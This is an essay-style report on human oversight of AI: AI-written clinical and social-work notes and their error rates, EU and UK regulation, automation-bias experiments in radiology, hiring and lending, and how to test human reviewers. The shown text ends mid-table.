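Access logs can expose an employee who looks up a former partner, and they do not make the reviewer's judgment any harder. They cannot show what someone copied by hand or told a friend. They also record how each employee works, so the company has to protect the logs too.

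### Harm to the reviewers

Workers in Nairobi said they felt uncomfortable going to work, according to Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data*. Less than two months after they spoke out, Meta ended its contract with Sama, and Sama said 1,108 people would lose their jobs. They received six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta says Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama rejects. A Kenyan workers' organisation thinks Meta was punishing staff for speaking to the press, and Meta had not responded to that allegation, according to the BBC's report on MyJoyOnline.

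Violent material can do more serious damage. In medical reports filed in a Nairobi lawsuit in 2024, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for the same contractor. Because they were claimants, the figure does not show how common the disorder is among moderators.

Some protections help both reviewers and the people whose content they review. Software can blur an image until the reviewer chooses to look, or mute a recording while showing its transcript. Automated triage protects users but exposes reviewers to more disturbing content. In the example of 10 million chats, a reviewer who read 200 random chats a day would see a credible threat about once in 500 working days, while one who read only flagged chats would see nearly two a day, along with many violent stories and jokes that the software mistook for threats. EU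 employers must assess risks to their workers' mental health, but that duty does not cover a contractor's office in Nairobi. The GDPR's rules on contracts with processors protect the data and do not require counselling or limits on exposure, though a company could add both to the contract.

### Too little to judge, or more than necessary

Suppose a chatbot user writes that his brother "won't hurt anyone again", and software flags the message. It could be a line from a play, relief after the brother's death or a plan to kill him. A reviewer who sees only that sentence can do little more than guess. If she reads the earlier chats, she may learn that the user is writing a play, but also that he takes medication for depression and that his brother abused him as a child.

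A company that lets a reviewer read everything will wrongly report fewer people to the police and miss fewer real threats, but it will expose the private lives of many innocent users. Google's search of the account of a father who had photographed his son for a doctor showed that more context does not always help.

A company can reduce how much a reviewer reads by letting her search for particular words, or open only the past week's messages, before she asks for more. The GDPR limits her to what is necessary but doesn't set a number of messages, and in a case like this she can't tell which ones she needed until she has read them.

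## AI-written notes of medical and social-work conversations

Many doctors and social workers now let software record a conversation and draft the official note, which they then correct and sign. Because they took part in the conversation, they can compare the draft with what they remember, and reviewing it doesn't reveal private information to someone new, as it does when an employee reads a stranger's chat. In the UK, 85 local authorities use such tools in social care, and 98% of general practitioners have access to one through a single supplier's platform, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Christian charity CARE.

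### From the recording to the signature

The doctor records the conversation on a phone or computer, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. A language model, which generates text by predicting likely words, condenses the transcript into a note with headings such as history, examination and plan. Some products also draft referral letters or suggest clinical codes. The doctor edits the draft note and approves it for the patient's record.

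Both the transcription and the summary can go wrong. In one cardiology clinic, the software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, according to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. The software also drafted the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer history. The chemotherapy error is more dangerous because it reads like ordinary advice, while a cardiologist will probably notice plant care in a list of drugs.

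NHS England has issued some of the most detailed guidance on AI-written notes. The UK is outside the EU but kept most of the GDPR in its own law. Under *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, whoever uses the tool is "responsible and accountable" for what enters the record. They must check every note, soon enough and with enough time for a meaningful review, and correct mistakes before saving it. A signature therefore identifies who is accountable for an error, but it does not prove that the person read the draft.

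### How often the notes are wrong

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations, in 18 experiments. Fifty doctors compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence, with two doctors for each note. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained something the transcript did not support. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% contained relevant information that the note left out. The doctors judged that 44% of the unsupported sentences and 17% of the omissions were major errors, meaning they could change the diagnosis or treatment.

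An invention was therefore more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major inventions by 286 to 84. There were roughly two major omissions for every three notes and one major invention for every five. Results varied widely between set-ups. One produced two major inventions and no major omissions in 25 notes, while another, which first extracted a list of facts, produced 25 major inventions. The researchers worked for Tortus, which sells such a tool. They started from finished transcripts, so the figures leave out mishearings.

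*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial products on 142 simulated or scripted consultations. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and a panel of two models then tried to refute each finding. The panel failed to refute at least one error in 31% of the notes. One product named a patient "Gemzar", the name of a chemotherapy drug, when the recording was inaudible. Another halved a dose of paracetamol. Two described physical examinations in telephone consultations. The products had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, the share was 25%.

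The result depends heavily on how strict the checker is. In a sample of 115 notes, the panel found errors in 28%. When the researchers told one of the panel's models to apply the standard of an informal reviewer, it found something to correct in 97%. A hospital that compares vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted. Two clinicians who checked small samples upheld 32 of 33 findings. They also saw 13 errors that the panel had rejected and judged all of them genuine, so 31% is probably too low. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, though they did not use its products in the study.

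Real consultations have produced similar omission figures. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 American physicians used a tool for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the assessed notes, compared with 15% in the Fox study. The physicians were judging their own notes, so they could count only the omissions they noticed.

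### What people miss when they sign

None of these studies measured how many errors doctors catch before they sign. According to *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use these tools, the published evidence does not show that reviewers are good at checking the notes or that they actually check them.

The closest evidence is a vendor's study, cited by Fox and colleagues, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes and clinicians without such help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians overlooked at least 74% of the faulty notes. But the automated reviewer may have flagged trivial points, and the clinicians were assessing notes for a study, not signing records of their own consultations.

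Human checking can work well on speech-recognition errors. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, reports that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human checking. These figures do not show how much the signing doctor contributed, and speech-recognition errors are often conspicuous.

Omissions are harder to catch than invented details. A doctor who reads an invented symptom can ask herself whether the patient mentioned it, but to notice a missing one she has to recall the conversation without help from the draft. A summary is also supposed to leave most things out. In the data from Asgari and colleagues, a consultation had about 110 sentences and the note about 29, and on average fewer than four of the omitted sentences belonged in the note.

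Automated checkers also have difficulty detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study of the three products, tested eight of them on pairs of notes that differed only in one flaw. The rate at which they gave the flawed note the lower score was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Guessing would give 0.5. A method that first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note does better, but it still caught only about a quarter of the notes with omissions.

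Doctors can use a fixed list to check every draft for allergies, medication, the diagnosis they gave, and tests they planned but have not yet done. A list helps only with expected omissions, so it would not remind a doctor that the patient mentioned on his way out that he sometimes thinks about ending his life.

Careful checking also takes up some of the time the tool saves. *For the record* summarises simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, or almost two hours for 25 patients. The cardiology clinic's first evaluation found about 30% less documentation time per visit. Without figures on the errors left in the notes, it is unclear whether this saving came from better drafts or from clinicians checking them less before signing.

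### Social workers' notes

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care advice organisation. The interviewees reported benefits including less administrative work and better relationships with the people they support. But the institute saw a "great risk" that inaccurate information would enter care records, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called the current approach to evaluating the tools "limited and light-touch".

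According to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the report also found that social workers accept full responsibility for the output but differ widely in how reliable they think it is and what they understand by a "human in the loop". Two social workers who sign similar documents may therefore have checked them very differently. Interviews cannot be used to measure how often errors get through, but CARE mentions reports of false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

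An omission in an AI-written social-work note can be harder to correct than a wrong drug in a medical note, which the patient or a pharmacist may notice. For example, a mother may say that she left her son alone for two minutes while she took out the rubbish, and the draft may say only that she left him alone. Because the sentence is true, a tired social worker may accept it. The mother may not see it until another official, who never met her, relies on it.

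### Handwritten notes contain errors too

Supporters of these tools reply that people also write bad notes. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from transcripts, and these contained slightly more invented content but fewer omissions than GPT-4's notes. They also cite an earlier study in which human notes averaged one error and four omissions. Their own two best AI set-ups left about 2.2 and 3.4 omissions per note, though the two studies may have counted differently. A comparison by another vendor, cited by Fox and colleagues, found invented content in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

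The reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject the tools for being imperfect, and the evidence does not show that either kind of note is clearly better. But a doctor who writes her own note has usually decided that what she leaves out is unimportant. When software chooses what goes into a draft, she may not realise that anything is missing. Mistakes in a widely used product can also recur in thousands of records, whereas one doctor's bad habits affect only her own patients.

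### When the tool is a medical device

In Great Britain, the regulator's guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (MHRA, July 2026), sets out when these tools count as medical devices. A tool is not a medical device if the manufacturer intends it only to transcribe or summarise a conversation for a clinician to review. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's approval. A summarising tool also becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even if the small print includes a disclaimer.

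The clinician's review thus helps keep a product out of device regulation. But the classification depends on what the manufacturer intends, so it would not change if doctors routinely signed notes without reading them. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics object that the MHRA relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* notes that suppliers on the NHS's approved list previously had to register their tools as Class I devices. Manufacturers generally certify Class I devices themselves, so the change removes little outside inspection, but it does remove their legal duties to monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents.

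In the EU, it is disputed whether tools that write plain summaries are medical devices. Gilbert, an expert quoted in Medtech Insight's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn*, thinks an EU regulator is unlikely to treat such summaries as part of diagnosis or therapy. The vendor Tandem Health argues in its *MDR Class IIa certification* that a tool is a device once it generates structured notes or summaries that directly inform care. Tandem has a commercial interest in a strict reading, because its certificate would then set it apart from uncertified competitors. The dispute matters for human oversight because a Class IIa device needs a notified body's approval, so Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to it from August 2028.

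### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A tool that is not a medical device is high-risk only if Annex III lists its use. The annex does not list general note-taking, but it does list assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services. A tool that a council buys to prepare such assessments may therefore be covered, and its provider would then consider whether the exemption in Article 6(3) applies.

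The exemption covers systems that do not materially influence the decision because they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. Recital 53 gives speech and text processing as an example of preparation. A system that only transcribes a benefits interview easily qualifies. One that summarises it is less certain to qualify, because a summary that omits the applicant's bad back can change the result without the caseworker noticing.

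Profiling removes the exemption because it already evaluates the person. A tool that condenses an applicant's answers prepares the caseworker's assessment, but one that adds "credibility: low" makes part of that assessment itself. Profiling alone does not make an unlisted system high-risk. Annex III does not name child protection, so software that rates a family's risk could fall outside the list unless it also controls access to a service.

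According to Hogan Lovells, human review cannot by itself qualify a system for the exemption, but it can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory. A general-purpose tool counts as high-risk if its provider's instructions and marketing do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. This could affect a general meeting assistant that social workers use for home visits.

### What remains without Article 14

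The GDPR applies to all these tools. Its accuracy principle requires the hospital or council to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and the person concerned can demand that a record be corrected or completed. The principle applies to the content of each record, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a hospital cannot excuse a wrong allergy in one patient's file by citing the vendor's average error rate.

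A data protection impact assessment will usually be mandatory. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also tells organisations to ask suppliers for their rates of errors and omissions, audit notes regularly, and treat automation bias as a risk. Doctors still have a professional duty to keep proper records, and medical secrecy covers the recording as well as the note.

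The doctor or social worker should tell people about the tool before the conversation starts. NHS England's guidance does not require explicit consent when the tool supports someone's own care, but it lets anyone refuse. Other countries can be stricter. In Germany, recording someone's private speech without authority is a crime, so a doctor there should ask first. A patient with a sore throat can refuse more easily than a parent who fears losing a child. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, found attitudes ranging from "enthusiasts" to the "resistant".

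### Keeping or deleting the recording

NHS England advises that organisations can delete the recording and the transcript once a professional has signed the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Data minimisation favours deletion. A recording contains a voice, relatives' remarks and much that is irrelevant to care, and it can leak.

The recording of a conversation is the only complete evidence of what an AI-written note should contain. Until someone deletes it, a doctor who doubts a sentence in the note can listen again. After that, she has only her memory, which the draft may have influenced. An auditor can still find contradictions within the note but is unlikely to find omissions. If a patient insists that she mentioned chest pain, nobody can check. The researchers who compared notes with transcripts could not have done their work with the signed notes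 alone.

The GDPR allows recordings to be stored for as long as the purpose requires, and checking accuracy is a legitimate purpose. A hospital could keep recordings for 30 days, give patients the note during that time, and then delete all but a random sample for auditors. If it produced 1,000 notes a month and kept 5% of the recordings, auditors would have 50 a month to compare with the notes. If they found errors in ten, the true error rate would probably be between about 9% and 31%. A sample of this size could reveal a serious problem but not a small decline in accuracy. The hospital would have to tell patients in advance that it stores and audits recordings.

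Keeping recordings for longer is easier to justify in child protection, where disputes about what someone said are common and the consequences severe. NHS England also tells organisations to pause deletion when someone requests a copy, so a mother who asks in time can secure the recording. If she first sees the note a year later, the recording will probably have been deleted.

### When a note decides the case

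NHS England considers that the right concerning automated decisions does not apply, because the tools make no decisions about care. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its credit scores, but the Court of Justice rejected it for cases where lenders draw strongly on the scores. The Court's reasoning could apply to some notes, but an ordinary note records a conversation rather than predicting behaviour, as a credit score does. A doctor who reads the note, examines the patient and chooses a treatment has made the decision herself.

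A note comes closer to being a decision when nobody checks it and an outcome follows from it. In a chest-pain consultation in the study by Fox and colleagues, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note stated that the patient was allergic to aspirin. If the doctor signed this note unread and the hospital's prescribing software then refused aspirin, which can be an urgent treatment for a heart attack, the refusal would arguably be a solely automated decision based on health data, because signing without reading is not meaningful human intervention. The hospital would then need one of the two narrow exceptions for such decisions.

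In a benefits case, an official may award points for each limitation in a social worker's note. If the social worker checked the note, a person established the facts, but if she did not and the official never meets the applicant, the software's summary may determine the award. The argument that the software makes the decision is strongest when it adds a rating, such as a high risk of neglect, that a child-protection panel almost always follows. As in SCHUFA, the panel might be unable to explain the rating to the parents.

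No court has yet applied the SCHUFA reasoning to an AI-written note, so these conclusions are uncertain. An authority can reduce the risk by having the responsible official go through the recorded facts with the person concerned before making a decision. The mother could then explain that she was gone for two minutes.

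## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

A doctor who signs an AI-written note and an officer who confirms a face match both have to notice when the software is wrong. At work it is hard to tell how often people catch its errors, because usually nobody knows the right answer at the time. Experimenters can measure this by using cases whose answers they already know. In face-matching experiments, people tended to follow the software's label even when it was wrong. Researchers have run similar tests with medical scans, job applications and loans.

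### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In a crossover study in China, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament on 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen and once without, in random order. The correct diagnosis came from surgery or, for patients who had no operation, from a panel of three senior specialists.

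With AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and average reading time fell from 14 to 9.4 seconds per scan. But in 132 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer when the AI was wrong. The researchers counted these as automation bias, which accounted for 45.5% of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with AI.

That percentage is a share of the mistakes the clinicians still made with AI. Without AI, they had made about 1,020. The study's figures, scaled to 1,000 readings, show both effects.

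| Readings | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (909) | 802 | 903 |
| AI was wrong (91) | 70 | 61 |
| All (1,000) | 872 | 964 |

Clinicians reading scans with AI did better than clinicians alone or the AI alone, which was right in 909 of 1,000 readings. When the AI was wrong, clinicians corrected it two thirds of the time, but they would have got more of those scans right without its advice.

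The nine sports medicine experts gained little from the AI because they were already right 96.5% of the time. Orthopaedic doctors without that training improved from 79.0% to 95.5%, but they were also much more likely than the experts to change their answers because of the AI, for better or worse.

The study tested several of the usual remedies at once. Before the test, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. The screen also colour-coded the AI's confidence level. Even so, the AI misled clinicians mostly when its confidence was only 25%. All twenty clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them.

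Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites the 45.5% figure as an example of that provision failing, but the figure alone does not show this, since the clinicians made far fewer mistakes with AI than without it. The interviews are better evidence for Bauer's point. People can know that automation bias exists and still not notice it in themselves, so a hospital learns little from a certificate that its overseers have taken a course on it.

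The researchers also used their existing readings to estimate what would happen if the software withheld its answer on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misleading cases would fall from 132 to 77, but total mistakes only from 290 to 265. They did not test this on new readers. The experiment was also far from ordinary practice, since the clinicians answered one question per scan, had no patient to examine and bore no responsibility for the result. Two of the researchers, who developed the model, worked for a medical AI company.

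### Mammograms in an experiment and in a screening programme

An earlier, much-quoted experiment had a bleaker result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, fell from 82% to 46%.

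The researchers simulated the AI, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study compared right advice with wrong advice and does not show how radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult cases unaided. Only five of the radiologists were in the very experienced group. The study is still a valid warning that experience does not make radiologists immune to wrong advice, but it is not suitable for estimating how often they accept mistakes today.

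In the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggested safeguards including displaying the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable. The knee study later displayed the AI's confidence, but this did not eliminate the problem. A physician quoted in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* said that, in a study in the medical journal JAMA, explaining the AI's predictions did not significantly offset the accuracy clinicians lost by using a systematically biased model.

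Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in an actual screening programme to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

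The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial makes it unlikely that AI raised the rate by more than about 18%, which was within the 20% limit the researchers set in advance.

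The trial and the experiments used AI for different tasks, which explains much of the difference in their results.

| | Knee scans | Mammogram experiment | Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Real, right on 91% of scans | Simulated, wrong on 12 of 40 | Real, in a screening programme |
| What it does | Shows a diagnosis and its confidence | Suggests a category | Decides whether one or two radiologists read the images, and supports detection |
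| Comparison | Same clinicians without AI | Same radiologists with correct advice | Two radiologists without AI |
| Outcome | Correct diagnoses | Correct categories | Cancers found and missed, false alarms |

In Sweden, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. This directed radiologists' attention to the images where it was most likely to matter. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the approach reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. Fewer people also saw the women's images, so this is a rare case in which a better check also protects privacy more.

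The trial measured the whole procedure, so it cannot show how often a radiologist noticed that the software was wrong. Cancers with a low score are the hardest mistakes to notice, because only one person reads those images and the score suggests that they are harmless. In a study of Norwegian screening data, the software version used in Sweden gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening and about 45% of the interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, only one person would have read the images for roughly one in eight of the cancers found by screening.

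In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the AI assessed each examination independently. The radiologists could not see the AI's results during this first reading, so automation bias could only arise in the joint discussion that followed for some cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high enough AI score sent a case to discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. In another comparison from the same study, one radiologist plus the AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists.

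### Recruiters and bank staff with a discriminatory recommender

Doctors can usually learn later whether a scan showed a tear or a tumour, but a recruiter rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, so an unfair recommendation can go unnoticed for years. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published in 2025, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, some from one programmed to be fair, and some decided without AI.

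The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made without AI were less biased by gender, but the participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their companies' interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

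The result is important because the AI Act classifies both recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk, and the participants did this kind of work professionally. However, their decisions in the experiment did not affect real applicants. Employees might be more careful when they must justify a refusal to a real person, or less careful after a thousand applications. The finding also concerns only one kind of error. A reviewer may reliably spot a miscalculated income but miss that the system favours men, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own.

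*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a 2023 study of software that preselects job applicants, found that people made better decisions when they verified the AI's choices more intensively. Checking thoroughly would mean opening the applications the software has rejected as well as those it recommends. Otherwise the recruiter can catch only what psychologists call errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on hiring, distinguishes these from errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. Missing a good applicant because nobody opened the rejected applications is an error of omission.

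### How a fair system can end in unfair decisions

*Michael is better than Mehmet* also addresses selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits one's own prejudices. An overseer who does this can add discrimination to a system that had none.

Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 100 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants, whatever their ethnic origin. An employee who reviews the refusals reverses 60 of every 100 wrong ones in the majority group but only 30 in a minority group, because she finds its members' explanations less convincing.

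| Per 1,000 creditworthy applicants | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused by the software | 100 | 100 |
| Reversed by the employee | 60 | 30 |
| Still refused | 40 | 70 |

The employee corrected 45% of the errors she saw and improved the result for both groups. But she also turned a system that treated the groups equally into a procedure that wrongly refuses minority applicants almost twice as often as majority applicants. If the software had wrongly refused 100 majority and 200 minority applicants, and she had reversed 45% of the refusals in each group, 55 and 110 would remain. An overseer who corrects the same share of errors in each group reduces the number of wrong refusals but leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged.

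The bank cannot see any of this without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. An overall reversal rate of 45% would look like evidence of diligent oversight. The bank can compare men and women, because Article 9 GDPR does not list sex as a special category of data. It does list ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, so the law that protects applicants' privacy also makes discrimination on those grounds harder to detect. Guessing ethnic origin from surnames would not avoid the problem, since the Court of Justice treats inferred sensitive information as sensitive too.

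### Article 4a and the authorities' objections

Article 4a of the AI Act, added in 2026, is meant to resolve this conflict. It lets providers and deployers use special-category data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions such as considering synthetic data first and deleting the sensitive data afterwards. It replaced Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems.

Article 4a operates within the GDPR. According to the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), in which the two EU data-protection bodies commented on the Commission's proposal, the article regulates a case of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g) GDPR, and all the GDPR's other conditions continue to apply. Data protection authorities would therefore be the first to supervise its use.

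The two bodies supported the extension in principle. They accepted that undetected bias can do more harm than the processing needed to find it, and that a system outside the high-risk list can still hurt people. Their objections concerned how far the proposal went:

- **Which systems.** For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. The proposal gave no examples of such systems, and they asked for some in the recitals.
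- **How necessary.** Article 10(5) had required processing to be "strictly necessary". The proposal required it to be "necessary" in one paragraph and "necessary and proportionate" in another. They wanted the stricter standard for everyone.
- **Permission or duty.** The proposal said that the rule "may" apply to other providers and deployers. They thought this left unclear whether these organisations had a duty to look for bias, which matters when they have to name a legal basis under the GDPR.

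The first objection is the strongest. Almost any company could say it wants to check its software for bias, but a music service that collected its listeners' religion to do so would create a greater risk than the one it was checking for. The balance is different for a bank, because a loan refusal can be serious and bias in lending is a real possibility.

Even for the bank, Article 4a may not cover the employee. The old rule came from a provider's duty to examine the data used to build a system, and it is unclear whether the new one covers bias that a person adds afterwards. The bank could argue that the software's refusal and the employee's review form one process, and that extending the rule to deployers makes little sense if it ignores what happens in use. An authority could reply that exceptions to Article 9 must be narrow and that prejudice among staff is not a defect of the AI system.

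Under these conditions, the bank must consider synthetic data first, so it should probably begin with invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name or another sign of origin, and compare how often staff reverse the refusals. That test exposes nobody's private data, but staff may recognise the invented files or behave better when they suspect a test, and the files contain only the differences that someone thought to include. If the bank then needs real data, it has to ask applicants for their ethnic origin, and those who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. It must delete the answers once it has corrected the bias, so it would have to ask again to find out whether the bias had returned.

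### Ben Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green drew a more radical conclusion from evidence of this kind. He argues that such policies rest on an untested assumption, "that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making", as quoted by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) in *Humanwashing*. If the assumption is false, requiring a human check does harm by making a flawed system look acceptable enough for a public body to adopt, and by giving that body someone else to blame when the system goes wrong. A council could buy an unreliable tool for assessing families because a social worker will review every result, then hold her responsible when she misses an error.

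Wilson and colleagues extend the argument to companies. They call it "humanwashing" when an organisation advertises a "human in the loop" without evidence that this person changes anything.

Whether Green is right depends on what would happen without the policy. If the council would otherwise not have bought the tool, the policy has done harm by making the purchase possible. If the council would have bought it anyway and let it decide alone, even an inattentive reviewer probably prevents some mistakes. EU law contains both situations. Article 22 GDPR prohibits certain fully automated decisions, so adding a person can make an otherwise unlawful system lawful, which is Green's concern. Article 14 of the AI Act applies alongside requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, and a provider cannot make up for failing those by adding an override button.

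Green's evidence concerned government decisions, and the objection is weaker in medicine. In the knee study, people and software together did better than either alone. But in the Commission's experiment with hiring and lending systems, the human reviewers made no difference to the discrimination.

Green proposed that public bodies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show empirical evidence that their planned oversight would work, before the public reviews and approves it. He did not propose letting algorithms decide without people.

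### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A philosophical account by Sterz and colleagues from 2024 helps to say what such a test should look for. It holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*:

- **Causal power:** the person has the means to intervene and reduce the risk.
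- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise the risk and what to do about it.
- **Self-control:** she is in charge of her own actions, and is not, for instance, exhausted or drunk.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

All four conditions are necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. They also help to identify why oversight fails. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had causal power, since they were free to choose another category, but they had no way to tell that this particular suggestion was wrong. The bankers and recruiters could also override the AI, but their interviews suggest that some of them lacked the intention, because they thought their employer wanted something other than fairness.

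The AI Act deals mainly with the first two conditions. Article 14 requires controls and understandable outputs, and Article 26 requires authority, competence and training. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could include reasonable shifts, which would help with self-control. Intentions are harder to regulate. An employer can comply with Article 26 and still reward staff for speed, so that each override reduces their bonus. *Beyond Automation*, an October 2026 paper on medical responsibility, argues that a clinician also needs independence to challenge a system, and warns that she may otherwise become a "procedural confirmer" of its output.

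Faas and colleagues studied motivation directly, in workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak, to concentrate on borderline cases, or to pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two approaches probably also catch more errors, but the last may keep people motivated while leading them away from the answers that most need checking. Twelve people are too few to generalise from, and the researchers did not count the errors participants caught, but the results suggest that telling reviewers to check everything can undermine the fourth condition.

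### Testing the overseer as well as the system

Providers test their systems for accuracy, but a good score is weak evidence of how well a system will work when a tired employee uses it. The experiments suggest that a test of the overseer needs cases with known answers, including some the system gets wrong. It also needs to compare the results of the system alone, the person alone, and the two together. The mammogram experiment did not measure the system alone or the person alone, so its striking figures are hard to use.

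The test also has to count both the wrong outputs a reviewer catches and the correct ones she overrules, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is useless.

Small tests measure individual reviewers imprecisely. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A hospital that tests 30 nurses with 20 errors each learns a good deal about the group and the screen design, but not enough to rank the nurses. The frequency of errors also affects the results, because someone who knows that nearly a third of the suggestions in a test are wrong will look harder than someone whose software has been right all week.

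AESIA's forced-error mode and the planted errors that the EDPS suggests are tests of this kind. There is still little evidence that particular remedies work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of reviews published in October 2026, found that the reviews mostly recommended remedies and rarely assessed how well they worked. It also notes individual experiments, including one on "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they can accept an answer.

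Bauer argues that people become less able to override a system when it is good, because they get little practice at finding errors. Bauer adds that an authority sees only the paperwork, such as who was assigned and trained. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so may benefit if companies worry about this, but the point is plausible. No single test can remove the difficulty, which is a reason to repeat tests during use as well as before a system goes live.

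### When the AI is better than its reviewer

This assumes that a reviewer who disagrees with the system is often right, which becomes less likely as systems improve. Suppose each case has only two possible answers, and a reviewer catches 60% of a system's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct results.

| System's errors per 1,000 cases | Caught | Correct results overruled | Errors after review |
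|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

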